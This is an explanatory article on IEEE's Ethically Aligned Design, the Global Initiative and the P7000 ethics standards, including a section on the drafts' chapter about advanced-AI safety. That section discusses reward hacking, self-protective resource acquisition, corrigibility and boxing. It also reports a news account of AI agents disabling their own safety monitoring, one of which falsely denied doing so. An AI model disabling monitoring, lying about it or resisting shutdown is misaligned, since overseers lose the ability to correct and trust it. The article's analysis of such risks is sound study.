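# IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design and its Global Initiative on autonomous and intelligent systems

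## What is the IEEE Global Initiative, and how was Ethically Aligned Design written?

The IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems is a largely volunteer programme on the ethics of artificial intelligence and robots. The standards arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) launched it in April 2016. Its members wrote *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long report of principles and recommendations for the people who build, use and regulate such systems. They published two drafts for public comment, in 2016 and 2017, and a First Edition in 2019. They also proposed a series of technical standards on ethics, numbered from P7000.

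IEEE is a professional society of engineers that had over 420,000 members in more than 160 countries when the First Edition of the IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design* came out. Besides running conferences and journals, it publishes technical standards, of which the 802.11 family behind Wi-Fi is probably the best known. The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) handles the standards work, and in 2019 it had more than 1,900 active standards and over 650 in development. *Ethically Aligned Design* is not a standard and was produced through a much looser procedure, which affects how much weight the text should be given.

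### Two ways of working at IEEE SA

A standard starts with a project authorisation request, a form that sets out the proposed standard's title, scope and purpose, and why it is needed. Once IEEE SA approves the request, a working group writes a draft. According to IEEE SA (2022), drafting takes from six months to more than three years, and the ballot that follows takes from six months to more than a year.

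The ballot is open to everyone who expressed an interest in the standard, including people who had no part in writing it. At least 75% of the vote must be in favour. Even then, the draft's sponsors must consider every negative vote that comes with comments (IEEE, 2023). According to IEEE SA's *Gaining the Final Approval*, a standards committee clears the draft for the ballot, a review committee then checks the project's documents, and the IEEE SA Standards Board makes the final decision.

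The Global Initiative belongs to a separate programme called Industry Connections, in which companies or individuals can meet, debate and publish through IEEE. Rudi Schubert, who directs the programme, told IEEE SA that its "participants can do anything except standards." To join, a group fills in a short form, IEEE SA's *Industry Connections Activity Initiation Document (ICAID)*, with its goal, its expected outputs and a few initial participants. If people are joining as individuals, the form recommends at least five, each with a different affiliation. A volunteer committee reviews the proposal and a governance board approves it. The charter runs for two years, and the group can ask for an extension.

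Such a group may produce white papers, workshops, software or proposals for new standards. These activities may lead to standards projects, but "they do not themselves develop IEEE standards," according to the programme's operations manual (IEEE SA, 2023). These are the current rules, and details may have differed in 2016, but the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* already carried a notice that it was "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD."

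Under this looser process, the initiative published its first draft eight months after its launch, about the time the quickest working group needs to produce a text for ballot. Its members could also write about Aristotle, autonomous weapons and the job market, which would not fit easily in a technical specification. But without a formal ballot, they had no duty to deal with each outside objection.

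### Origins, people and purpose

The First Edition dates the initiative's work from 2015, so some of the groundwork came before the public launch. Eileen M. Lach, then IEEE's general counsel, was an early champion. The First Edition's acknowledgements call her conviction that the subject was urgent a "strong catalyst" for the initiative inside IEEE. She also read both drafts in full before publication. Konstantinos Karachalios, the managing director of IEEE SA, backed the initiative too.

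Raja Chatila chaired the initiative. He is a roboticist at the Institute of Intelligent Systems and Robotics in Paris and a past president of IEEE's robotics society. The vice chair, Kay Firth-Butterfield, had come up with the idea of a "chief values officer", a senior manager responsible for the ethics of a company's products. John C. Havens, the executive director, had written *Heartificial Intelligence*, a popular book on machines and human values. An executive committee and a growing number of topic committees, each with its own chairs, worked under these three. The topic committees did most of the writing.

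In a short background paper, the IEEE Global Initiative said it wanted to move "beyond the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" surrounding the technology. It expected that building ethical values into design would both help innovation and calm fears. This is a hopeful premise, since it assumes that ethics and commercial success are mostly compatible. But the First Edition implies that the two can conflict, since it says that benefits to humanity and the natural environment should come before commercial considerations.

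A second argument, made in Standards University's *Ethical Standards for AI/AS Development*, an article on a standards education site, was that a society has to work out its ethical aims before it creates the technology. The article warned that acting first and thinking about the drawbacks later could take humanity "to places where nobody wants to go." That makes the design stage the natural time to intervene, and the initiative's mission statement accordingly focused on the people involved in it. In 2016 it referred to technologists who are "educated, trained, and empowered" to put ethical considerations first. A year later the initiative had widened this to every stakeholder in design and development, among whom it counted governments.

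The background paper names two main outputs, the report and ideas for standards projects that members could pass on to IEEE. By the time of the first draft, IEEE had approved three projects that grew out of the initiative, and by 2019 there were fourteen.

### Three editions

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | First Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 13 December 2016 | December 2017 | 2019 |
| Contributors | over 100 | over 250 | "more than a thousand", by IEEE SA's count |
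| Structure | 8 committee sections | 13 committee sections | 11 chapters |
| Size | 136 pages; over 80 issues and candidate recommendations | over 120 issues and candidate recommendations | 291 pages |
| Public comment | over 200 pages | over 300 pages | drew on the comments on both drafts |
| Status of the advice | candidate recommendations | candidate recommendations | recommendations |

The last figure for contributors comes from a resolution of IEEE SA's Board of Governors, which is reprinted in the First Edition, but an earlier chapter of the same book refers to "hundreds of global experts." The larger number may include people in the standards working groups, which already had more than 400 members in 2017, compared with the initiative's 250. It is safer to say that several hundred people wrote the text and that more had some connection with it.

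The IEEE Global Initiative released version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) as a request for input, with a deadline of 6 March 2017. Members planned to review the replies at a meeting in Austin, Texas, that June. Organisations that took part included Privacy International, which sent its *Submission to the IEEE Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence*. The initiative published the responses it received. Its *EADv2 Feedback*, from the second round, reproduces each contribution with only the font and spacing changed.

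Many commenters on version 1 found it "fairly 'Western'" in outlook. The initiative agreed, explaining that its first hundred members came mostly from North America and the European Union. It recruited people from China, Japan, Korea, Brazil, Mexico, Russia, Iran, Thailand and elsewhere, had the summary translated into several languages, and set up a committee on classical ethics that looked beyond European philosophy to traditions such as Confucianism, Shinto and Ubuntu. Others had asked for consistent definitions, so a new committee began work on a glossary.

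So public comment did change the report, at least in its broad direction, but it is harder to tell whether it changed individual passages. In its summary of version 2, the IEEE Global Initiative admitted that it had meant to accept or review all the feedback directly but had been "(happily) overwhelmed" by the response. In a formal ballot, the drafters could not have used the volume of feedback as a reason for not doing so.

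### How the committees wrote: the black-box example

Each committee divided its subject into "issues." An issue normally had a background passage and one or more candidate recommendations, and most also had a list of further reading. The recommendations were deliberately called "candidate" because committee members had not necessarily agreed on the text, and being listed as a member did not imply endorsement of the contents.

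In version 1, the committee on research and design methods raises an issue titled "Use of black-box components." A black box here is software that developers build into a product without fully understanding how it works. The committee names deep learning as a growing source of such software. It concedes that for the foreseeable future developers will probably be unable to guarantee that their systems behave as intended in every circumstance, but it insists that the humans who design, build, test and use the systems remain responsible for the resulting errors and harms.

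Under the candidate recommendations, engineers may not presume that a system works if it could affect people's safety or well-being. They must assess the ethical risks of the black-box part and reduce them where possible. They should be able to describe what the system will do or, failing that, reconstruct what it did, as investigators do with a flight recorder after a crash. If the inner workings stay opaque, they should look for indirect ways to validate results and detect harm. They should use black-box components "only with extraordinary caution and ethical care", because nobody can fully inspect the results by ordinary means.

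The First Edition includes the same issue and keeps most of the argument, but it drops the call for extraordinary caution and, from this passage, the sentence that leaves responsibility with the humans. It replaces them with duties for organisations. Developers should document and audit their systems, people who suffer harm should have access to a remedy, and companies should carry out "ethical due diligence" before they deploy anything. Ideally, an international body such as IEEE or ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, would define due diligence. Otherwise, each corporation should write its own definition.

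The revision is more practical. By 2019 deep learning was in so many products that a rule requiring extraordinary caution would have covered a large part of the industry, and few engineers could have acted on it. But the new text also leaves more for companies to decide, at least until somebody writes the missing standard. Neither edition gives a threshold, so an engineer who has documented the system, audited it and looked for harms still cannot learn from the report whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The method was good at naming a problem and listing sensible responses, but it was not designed to determine how much of each response is enough.

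The candidate recommendations had to become recommendations before the First Edition appeared. The plan in 2017 was for committees to vote on them under rules modelled on IEEE SA's own. According to the published account of the vetting, reviewers also checked whether each chapter was mature, consistent with the rest and in agreement with IEEE's existing policy statements, and whether it kept IEEE neutral in fields where IEEE might later become active. The 2019 book omits the chapters of three committees, including the one on artificial general intelligence.

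### The eight General Principles

The report's most quotable part is its list of General Principles, which grew with each edition. Version 1 had four, on human benefit, responsibility, transparency, and education about misuse. Version 2 had five, with well-being now a principle in its own right. The First Edition has eight, and the new ones are data agency, effectiveness and competence:

1. **Human rights.** Systems must respect, promote and protect internationally recognised human rights.
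2. **Well-being.** Their creators must treat an increase in human well-being as a primary measure of success.
3. **Data agency.** People must be able to access their data and share it securely, so that they keep control over their identity.
4. **Effectiveness.** Creators and operators must give evidence that a system works and is fit for its purpose.
5. **Transparency.** It should always be possible to discover the basis of a particular decision.
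6. **Accountability.** A system must provide an unambiguous rationale for every decision.
7. **Awareness of misuse.** Creators must guard against all potential misuses and risks of a system in operation.
8. **Competence.** Creators must specify the knowledge and skill that safe operation requires, and operators must have it.

The members call these imperatives and word them strictly, using "always", "all decisions" and "all potential misuses." Given the black-box issue, principles 5 and 6 look out of reach for much of the technology they cover, since Ethically Aligned Design also accepts that some of these processes will remain partly opaque. Its longer text on transparency is milder, saying that different people need different kinds of explanation and calling for standards with measurable, testable levels. One of the P7000 projects set out to supply those standards.

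Well-being is the most unusual entry, because most codes of technology ethics concentrate on harms to avoid. The members thought this too narrow. They pointed out that developers usually judge success by profit, productivity or growth, plus the absence of bad side effects. A product can be legal, profitable and safe by those measures without benefiting the people who use it. It may even damage their mental health, their sense of themselves or their ability to reach their own goals. The usual figures would not reveal this damage, but creators who measure well-being directly have a chance to notice it. The philosophical root is Aristotle's *eudaimonia*, usually translated as flourishing. For measurement, the members turned to the OECD's guidelines on subjective well-being, which cover how people rate their own lives, and to Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's capability approach, which focuses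 on what people are actually able to do and be.

Many of the measures on the reading list, such as the World Happiness Reports and the OECD's Better Life Index, describe whole countries, so the maker of a scheduling app or a care robot cannot easily use them to trace its own effect. The principle also makes well-being "a primary success criterion", which leaves room for others, and gives no rule for when well-being conflicts with revenue.

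### Whose view is it?

According to a disclaimer on the opening page of the First Edition, the opinions in the book belong to the people who wrote it and "do not necessarily reflect the official policy or position" of IEEE or of the writers' institutions. Version 2 had a blunter notice that the document was not a position, policy statement or formal report of IEEE.

The First Edition reprints a resolution in which the Board of Governors of IEEE SA "endorses and offers" the book to businesses, governments and the public "for consideration and guidance." The note on how the document was prepared describes the board's support in weaker terms: the board commends the consensus-building process and offers the work for consideration. IEEE's standards arm has therefore endorsed the book as worth reading and using, but IEEE as a whole has not adopted the recommendations as policy, and some contributors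 may not agree with all of them.

Writers citing the First Edition can accurately say "the IEEE Global Initiative recommends" and may add that IEEE SA's board endorsed it. Writing "IEEE's view is" would be an overstatement, and "the IEEE standard requires" would be wrong. Citing the 2016 and 2017 drafts calls for more caution because their recommendations were still candidates. A company that promises to follow *Ethically Aligned Design* is making a voluntary commitment to follow advice, and the report contains no agreed requirements that an assessor could use to check that promise.

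## How far did the initiative deal with the safety of advanced AI?

The 2016 and 2017 drafts each had a full section on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), ability far beyond that. The First Edition has no such section. The 2016 section filled only seven of the draft's 136 pages, but it was technically specific for its time, with a list of research goals, a design rule and a plan for oversight inside the laboratory.

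### Who wrote the chapter

Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah chaired a committee of six. The membership lists printed with version 1 name Bourgon as chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Mallah directed AI projects at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and ran advanced analytics at Cambridge Semantics, a software company. He also chaired the committee on autonomous weapons. The other members were Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bart Selman of Cornell, Carrick Flynn of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Roman Yampolskiy, who ran a cyber security laboratory at the University of Louisville.

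Most of the committee's members worked on long-term AI safety, and they wrote or co-wrote six of the eighteen papers, books and essays cited. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote another three, including *Superintelligence* (2014). For technical detail, the committee relied most on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, with Christiano and four colleagues. Drawing on such a small field made the chapter precise, but it also meant that few committee members were likely to question whether AGI deserved a chapter.

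People interested in the safety of advanced AI also sat on other committees. Three researchers from Cambridge's centres for existential risk and the future of intelligence helped write the General Principles, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, worked on embedding values in machines.

### Why capable systems need more safety work

The committee started with the problem of badly specified goals. Engineers often give a learning system an objective function, a formula that scores its behaviour, and train it to score highly. If the formula captures their intentions imperfectly, the system can score well while doing something nobody wanted. The committee argued that this becomes more dangerous as systems optimise more complex objectives, with more autonomy and in more domains.

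The committee took some examples from *Concrete Problems*. A system may gain control of its reward channel and collect the reward without doing the task, its training may fail to carry over when conditions change, or it may try dangerous actions while learning. The committee also took a more contested claim from Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, that sufficiently capable systems will tend to acquire resources and protect themselves unless their designers give them a reason not to. They reasoned that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. The committee presented this as a theoretical argument, which it was in 2016.

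The advice was to put significantly more effort into safety as capabilities grow, and to cultivate a "safety mindset", an idea adapted from the security specialist Bruce Schneier, who had described how security engineers habitually look for the ways a system could fail. Research teams should also pursue five goals:

1. Contribute to research on concrete safety problems.
2. Make systems transparent, so that operators can follow their reasoning, and develop enough theory to know whether a system will stay safe after a jump in ability or a move from a small test to the wider world.
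3. Build secure environments for testing potentially unsafe systems, including ways of "boxing" them, which means confining them.
4. Make systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs, unfamiliar data or a sudden gain in their own capabilities.
5. Ensure that systems are corrigible: operators can shut them down or modify them, and the systems help with this or at least do not resist.

Corrigibility needs separate attention because a system scored on finishing a task scores lower if somebody stops it halfway, so the objective itself can favour staying switched on. The committee cited two recent papers on the problem, but neither offered a general solution, and engineers in 2016 had no established method for ensuring corrigibility. Yet the wording is stricter here than anywhere else in the list. Teams should "work to" achieve transparency and graceful failure, but they should "ensure"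 corrigibility.

### Building safety in from the start

The committee doubted that a company could build a powerful system first and make it safe afterwards, because some development methods produce systems that are harder to align with their operators' interests. At one extreme is the brain, which natural selection produced by trial and error. Re-engineering a brain so that it could be trusted with unchecked power would be very difficult. At the other extreme would be a perfectly rational and understandable machine. The committee expected real systems to fall in between, combining human design with methods such as gradient descent, which adjusts a system's internal numbers step by step to improve its score. Developers now train the leading models by gradient descent, so the field has moved far towards the extreme that the committee thought harder to align.

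The chapter uses the programming language C to illustrate the harm that waiting can do. A language needs a way to mark where a piece of text ends. It can store the length in front of the text or put a special zero character at the end. The designers of C chose the zero character because it saved memory and made for elegant code. But this means that a program copying text does not have its length in advance. If the text is longer than the space set aside for it, the copy can run over into neighbouring memory, and an attacker can exploit this by supplying text that is too long. Decades later, the committee described this flaw, called a buffer overflow, as still among the most common and damaging types of software vulnerability.

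The analogy is a good warning that early choices can become hard to undo, but it is less helpful as a guide to what to choose. The designers of C had a known alternative, and storing the length would have added little overhead. AI developers in 2016 had no equally powerful substitute for deep learning that they knew to be easy to align. The recommendation that teams take "great care" to pick a method that leads to an easily aligned system assumes that such a method is available.

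Ethically Aligned Design recommends that dangerous systems be "safe by design", meaning that external precautions should prove unnecessary if everything goes according to plan. A system that has strong incentives to manipulate its operators, but cannot because they have restricted its actions, does not meet this definition, however well the restriction holds. Containment, monitors, tripwires and limits on action are worth having, but only as fail-safes for a system that does not need them. (IEEE later wrote a separate standard on fail-safe design, IEEE 7009.) The rule is a useful corrective to the idea that strong enough containment is sufficient. It is hard to apply, though, because a laboratory has to know its system's incentives before it can tell whether the system passes.

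### Review boards and the common good

The rest of the chapter is about researchers. The committee observed that they tend to be optimistic about their own projects and may face unfamiliar moral questions, including whether some AI systems have moral weight themselves. It recommended that organisations set up review boards of impartial experts with varied knowledge, as medicine and social science already do. Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Lucid AI, had such boards at the time.

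The committee recommended that a board of experts follow a project from its start, and that the organisation decide in advance which events would trigger a special review. It suggested three: a system greatly exceeds expectations, improves itself rapidly, or shows a failure of corrigibility. Setting the triggers early is probably the most practical idea in the chapter, since a team that has just had a breakthrough is badly placed to judge whether it is a warning sign. But the committee did not say who should appoint the experts or whether they could stop a project. Part of its case for boards was that they protect companies from legal liability and damage to their reputation, and a board that exists for those reasons may be reluctant to deliver bad news. Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer who commented on version 2 as a whole, asked the initiative to acknowledge the failures of self-regulation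 and to recommend unbiased third-party checks.

The committee also asked for designs that would turn out well "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team". It said that researchers should share safety work freely across companies and countries, and that anyone worried that their own laboratory was falling behind on safety should be able to tell the wider research community without fear of retribution. It considered the case for publishing other results less clear, because they might have great economic and political consequences.

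The chapter ends with Bostrom's common good principle, which is that developers should build superintelligence solely for everyone's benefit and follow "widely shared ethical ideals". Few people would object to this, which is partly why it settles very little. The committee did not say who determines which ideals are widely shared, or what should happen when a company and a government disagree about them.

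### What version 2 changed

By December 2017 the chapter had grown from seven pages to ten, with the same overall argument. The committee added definitions, which version 1 had needed. The earlier text mostly referred to "highly capable" systems. Its closest thing to a definition of AGI was in the membership list at the back, which described a system that performs at least as well as a human "in multiple arenas", wording that, read literally, could cover a program that is good at two board games.

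The new draft also cited a survey of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues (2017). Taken together, the respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. This was some outside evidence that specialists took the prospect seriously, although their opinions are weak evidence of whether the safety problems are real or which remedies would work.

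The list of goals for research teams grew from five to seven. The closing norm now came from the principles of the Future of Life Institute, Mallah's employer, rather than from Bostrom's book. The two versions are close in substance, but the institute's adds that the benefits should not go to a single state or organisation. The institute's principles were a better basis for a consensus document than one philosopher's proposal because many researchers had signed them.

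### Too much alarm, or too little?

AGI Inc. complained in 2017 that the chapter spread fear. Karen Rivoire, a human-resources executive, made a related point about version 2 as a whole in replies that the IEEE Global Initiative published. She wrote that sustainability campaigns had shown that fearmongering does not work, and she wanted an end to images of robots taking over. The tone of the 2016 chapter does not really support the charge, since the chapter begins with the prospect of unprecedented prosperity and treats the dangers as engineering problems. Still, a reader who thinks AGI is impossible or very remote could reasonably ask why a society of engineers was writing about it.

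Bryson and Winfield, both committee co-chairs in the initiative, argued in *Standardizing Ethical Design for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2017) that the expectation of human-like machines had blinded society to the AI it already had. Industry had used AI since at least the 1980s, for example to check circuit boards and credit card transactions. Their article was not a reply to the AGI chapter and does not disprove its warnings, but it explains why people working on the same report could differ over how much space to give a future technology.

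Other commenters wanted the initiative to go further. Nathan Obrien asked it to put alignment in the title and to replace "well-being" with "good and aligned" AI. He gave the example of a Tetris-playing program that paused the game indefinitely when it was about to lose. He also cited Bostrom's thought experiments, in which a superintelligence told to make people smile fixes their faces in permanent smiles, and one told to make them happy puts electrodes in their brains. These examples are awkward for *Ethically Aligned Design* because well-being is its central value. The document treats well-being as a measure of success for human developers, who can notice when the measure has gone wrong. Obrien's examples show why it would be risky to make the same measure the goal of a powerful optimiser.

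Emil Vlad, a professional engineer, accepted one piece of advice in theory, apparently the safe-by-design recommendation, but pointed out that companies often neglect it even in today's automated systems. He mostly blamed managers under pressure from schedules, costs and competitors, and he wanted laws that would make companies bear the cost of accidents. He also doubted that people would ever understand some very advanced systems, since they build them to solve problems beyond human ability. His point about incentives is the more serious difficulty for the chapter, because the 2016 recommendations all rely on research teams and their employers acting voluntarily. They include nothing to help a careful laboratory that is losing ground to a careless one.

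Some evidence on the warnings has since come from OpenAI. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported two cases in which the company's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. This fits the committee's expectation that unintended behaviour would matter more as systems gained autonomy, and it supports the advice not to rely on monitors as the first line of defence. It is much weaker evidence for the claim about self-protection, because OpenAI said the behaviour might be a "benign" excess of persistence and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Two cases also do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

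### Why the First Edition has no AGI chapter

In the acknowledgements of the First Edition, the IEEE Global Initiative said it had been unable to include three chapters "for timing reasons". These covered AGI and ASI, autonomous weapons, and extended reality (virtual and augmented environments). The Initiative thanked the chairs and described the committees' work as ongoing. The chapters could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or another IEEE publication once they had completed their review and IEEE had accepted them. Bourgon and Mallah were still listed as chairs, and Mallah was still on the executive committee.

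The published record does not show whether timing was the only reason the chapter was held back, but there is no good reason to say that IEEE suppressed it. Autonomous weapons and superintelligence were two of the most disputed subjects in the drafts, and the vetting before publication included a check on IEEE's neutrality, so a cautious reviewer could have slowed both chapters down. "Timing" could also cover a chapter that was late because reviewers kept asking for changes. However, the chapter on extended reality was held back too, though its subject was not controversial in the same way, and this fits the official explanation better.

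The 2019 text omitted the chapter's specific advice on corrigibility, boxing and rapid gains in capability, so a company that adopted only that text would have missed it. The executive summary lists concerns about privacy, discrimination, lost skills, economic harm, the security of critical infrastructure and "possible negative long-term effects on societal well-being", but does not mention AGI or systems that escape their operators' control. The book keeps some related ideas, such as transparency and a call to identify decisions that people should never delegate to machines.

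### A small share, but more than most

The AGI chapter takes up about 9% of the 80 pages of committee sections in version 1, and it contains four of the more than eighty issues, or about 5%. That is a modest share, but other guidelines of the period often didn't cover the subject at all. Thilo Hagendorff, in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), found it striking that none of the guidelines he examined discussed malevolent AGI or existential threats. The IEEE drafts do not fit that description, although their concern was mistaken objectives rather than malevolence. The First Edition comes much closer to fitting it.

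*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), the larger review, covers 200 guidelines and recommendations. It opens by listing privacy breaches, algorithmic discrimination, and security and reliability problems as the ethical concerns raised by the spread of AI. All three editions of *Ethically Aligned Design* deal mostly with concerns of this kind.

Counting pages on AGI misses long-term content about existing AI. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, separates a technology's capabilities from its impacts. Existing AI can have effects that last for generations, and researchers who reserve "long-term" for very advanced systems may overlook them. On that reading, the 2019 book kept some of its long-term content, since it deals with the lasting effects of present-day systems on well-being, work and institutions, but it lost the treatment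 of much more capable systems.

### Global Initiative 2.0

Safety became a main theme again in 2023, when the executive committee agreed to renew the programme as Global Initiative 2.0. According to IEEE, the new phase will produce a report called "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance". The report is meant to move AI governance beyond merely reducing risks to a "Safety First Principle", with safety built into design from the start and assessed throughout a system's life. Members will also explore a new family of standards for generative AI and large language models, write toolkits for particular industries and government, recruit a community of "AI Safety Champions", and promote the existing 7000 series.

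None of these plans mentions AGI or refers to the 2016 chapter by name. IEEE singles out the danger of disinformation and its effect on politics and public trust. "Safety by design" also seems to have a broader meaning than before. In 2016 it was a test of whether a particular system, if everything went according to plan, would be safe even without its restrictions. In the new programme it is closer to a general commitment to think about safety early. IEEE complains on the working group's site that people often misunderstand "safety" outside reliability engineering, where it has a settled meaning, and that this causes trouble for engineers and regulators. The complaint is fair, but the site does not define the term for AI.

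The shift away from risk could also lead a company that takes "safety first" seriously to decline to build a system whose dangers it cannot assess, where ordinary risk management would have let it go ahead with some mitigations. But without a definition or a threshold, the same company could adopt the slogan and change nothing. The planned report is the natural place to settle this, but IEEE still describes it as future work, and its page on the renewed initiative lists no finished publications.

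## What do the P7000 standards require, and are they used?

Unlike *Ethically Aligned Design*, the P7000 standards contain requirements that an outsider can check, although many of these concern how an organisation works rather than how its product behaves. By late 2026 IEEE had published nine of the first fourteen standards. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, and there is little evidence that companies follow them.

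### Where the series stands

The table draws on two IEEE pages. IEEE SA's *IEEE portfolio of AIS technology and impact standards and standards projects* gives the position in January 2026. IEEE SA's *PARs Under Development*, a committee's list from July 2026, updates part of it. (PARs are project authorisation requests.)

| Number | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 7000 | Ethical concerns in system design | Published 2021 |
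| 7001 | Transparency | Published 2021 |
| 7002 | Data privacy | Published 2022 |
| 7003 | Algorithmic bias | Published 2024 |
| P7004 | Children's and students' data | In progress |
| 7005 | Employers' use of staff data | Published 2021 |
| P7006 | Personal data agents | On neither list |
| 7007 | Shared concepts for ethical robotics | Published 2021 |
| P7008 | Nudging by machines | In progress |
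| 7009 | Fail-safe design | Published 2024 |
| P7009.1 | Interventions when a system behaves anomalously | In progress |
| 7010 | Effects on human well-being | Published 2020 |
| P7011 | Trustworthiness of news sources | In progress |
| 7012 | Machine-readable privacy terms | Published 2025 |
| P7013 | Facial analysis | On neither list |
| 7014 | Emulated empathy | Published 2024 |
| 7014.1 | Emulated empathy in general-purpose AI | Published 2026 |
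| P7015 | Data and AI literacy | In progress |
| P7018 | Security of generative models | In progress |
| P7022 | Generative and agentic AI in business | In progress |

IEEE has probably dropped P7006 and P7013. The two lists also include more than a dozen other projects numbered in the 7000s, on subjects from the metaverse to forensic technology.

The work has been slow. By the end of 2020, IEEE had published only one of the standards, IEEE 7010. The project on nudging, which *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) dates to 2017, is still unfinished. IEEE SA's project request for the fail-safe standard gave a target date of October 2019. The standard came out in July 2024, seven years after IEEE approved the project, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024). During those seven years,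 large language models went from research prototypes to everyday products.

The published documents also differ in strength. A full standard uses "shall" for steps an organisation must take before it can claim to conform. IEEE 7010 and 7014.1 are recommended practices, which mostly use "should".

### IEEE 7000: from values to requirements

IEEE 7000 is a process standard that sets out steps for an organisation to take while designing a system. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC later adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, which places it beside their general standards on managing a system's life cycle.

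*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes the standard's method, which it calls value-based engineering. Spiekermann and Winkler were both members of the standard's working group, and Sarah Spiekermann was its vice-chair, so the article is more reliable on what the standard contains than on how well it works. Before a project starts, the organisation's leaders have to commit time and money to it and agree to involve a wide range of outsiders. A "Value Lead", who knows both moral philosophy and engineering, guides the work but does not take sole charge of the ethics.

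**Exploring the context.** The team works out where people will use the system and whom it will affect. Spiekermann and Winkler illustrate this with an exercise at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, in which students analysed a location-tracking system for a fashion shop with older customers. One group had read a list of common values and named privacy as the main ethical issue. Another group had read no list but visited the shop and talked to customers. This group concluded that helpfulness mattered most, because these customers cared less about privacy once they got quick service in return. Spiekermann and Winkler treat this as evidence that ready-made lists narrow a team's view. But only the second group visited the shop, so the exercise cannot show whether the list or the visit made the difference.

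**Drawing out values.** The team and representatives of the people affected then answer three questions, each taken from a moral theory:

- What would the system do, for good or ill, if people used it on a large scale? (utilitarianism)
- How would it change the character of the people affected in the long run? (virtue ethics)
- Which of the team's own principles does it touch that they would want society to keep? (duty ethics)

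If the local culture has another ethical tradition, the standard encourages adding a fourth question from it. The team sorts the answers into core values, which people want for their own sake, and "value qualities", the specific things that support or undermine those values. Stakeholders rarely think of everything, so the team adds what they missed, drawing on law and philosophy.

Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values by importance to the organisation. They use seven criteria, including whether the system is good for society, whether the organisation avoids using people merely as a means, and whether it considers existing ethical guidelines. In the shop example, data protection law would move privacy back up towards the top. The lists that the Value Lead kept from the team at the beginning are therefore used at this stage. This order is sensible, but it makes the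 result less purely the stakeholders' own. In practice the ranking determines which value engineers work on first, which looks much like a trade-off, although Spiekermann and Winkler say that the method does not treat values as trade-offs.

**Writing requirements and designing by risk.** The team turns each value quality into an "ethical value requirement", then asks what could prevent the system from meeting it. Each threat needs a "control", usually a technical feature. For high-risk systems, the team must also estimate how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and record the risk that remains. Some requirements call for management action instead, such as providing enough staff to respond when someone uses the help button in the shop's app.

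The organisation records all of this in a Value Register, using numbers to link each feature to the value behind it. After launch, the organisation checks whether the expected benefits have appeared. If they have not, or if new harms emerge, it can repeat the analysis.

### From privacy to a testable requirement

Spiekermann and Winkler follow one value, privacy, through most of these steps. One of its qualities is informed consent. They require that users can consent to the processing of their data in an easy and informed way, and they define "informed" to mean that the information is instantly accessible and understandable to laypeople.

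An assessor could not yet test this, because two people may disagree about whether a notice is understandable. The method allows a team to add a measurable threshold. Spiekermann and Winkler do not give one, but a team could require that, after one minute with the notice, 90% of a sample of non-specialist users can correctly state what data the company collects and who receives it. A plausible threat is that the legal department keeps adding clauses until nobody reads the text, and a suitable control would be to limit the notice's length and repeat the test before each release.

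The weakness is that the innovation team sets its own thresholds, including the 90%. A team that chose 60% could have followed the process just as faithfully. An auditor can confirm that the company met its threshold, but the standard does not determine whether that threshold was demanding enough.

### What the case studies found

In three case studies that Spiekermann and Winkler cite, stakeholders came up with an average of 16 to 19 values each. In one of them, innovation management students examined a Vienna telemedicine start-up's platform and identified 54 distinct ways it could violate values and 63 positive values it could promote. Spiekermann and Winkler also report that the method uncovers ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development.

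These results are counts of ideas, and people who are asked three separate questions about ethics will naturally think of more ethical problems, many of which may be trivial. The results show that the method usefully widens a team's attention, but they do not show that the finished product is better for anyone.

In a debriefing interview with Spiekermann, the chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform estimated that the method brings an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and said he would "definitely use it again". This is encouraging evidence from practice, but it is one manager's impression, given to an author of the method.

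In the telemedicine case, however, the company had already settled its business purpose, and its managers were reluctant to change it. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore recommend using the method as early as possible, and warn that applying it to an existing system takes heavy investment. The method also requires suppliers to give access to their own systems, which many will not do. A company that builds its product on another firm's language model would probably run into this problem immediately.

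### IEEE 7001: grading transparency

IEEE 7000 applies to the design process, while IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency for the system itself. It has separate scales for five audiences: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. For users, the lower levels involve documentation and training material. At higher levels, the system must be able to explain on request why it has just done something and, higher still, what it would do in a hypothetical situation. A delivery robot that keeps good logs could therefore score well on the scale for investigators but badly on the one for the public. The standard leaves it to designers, buyers or regulators to decide which level a product needs.

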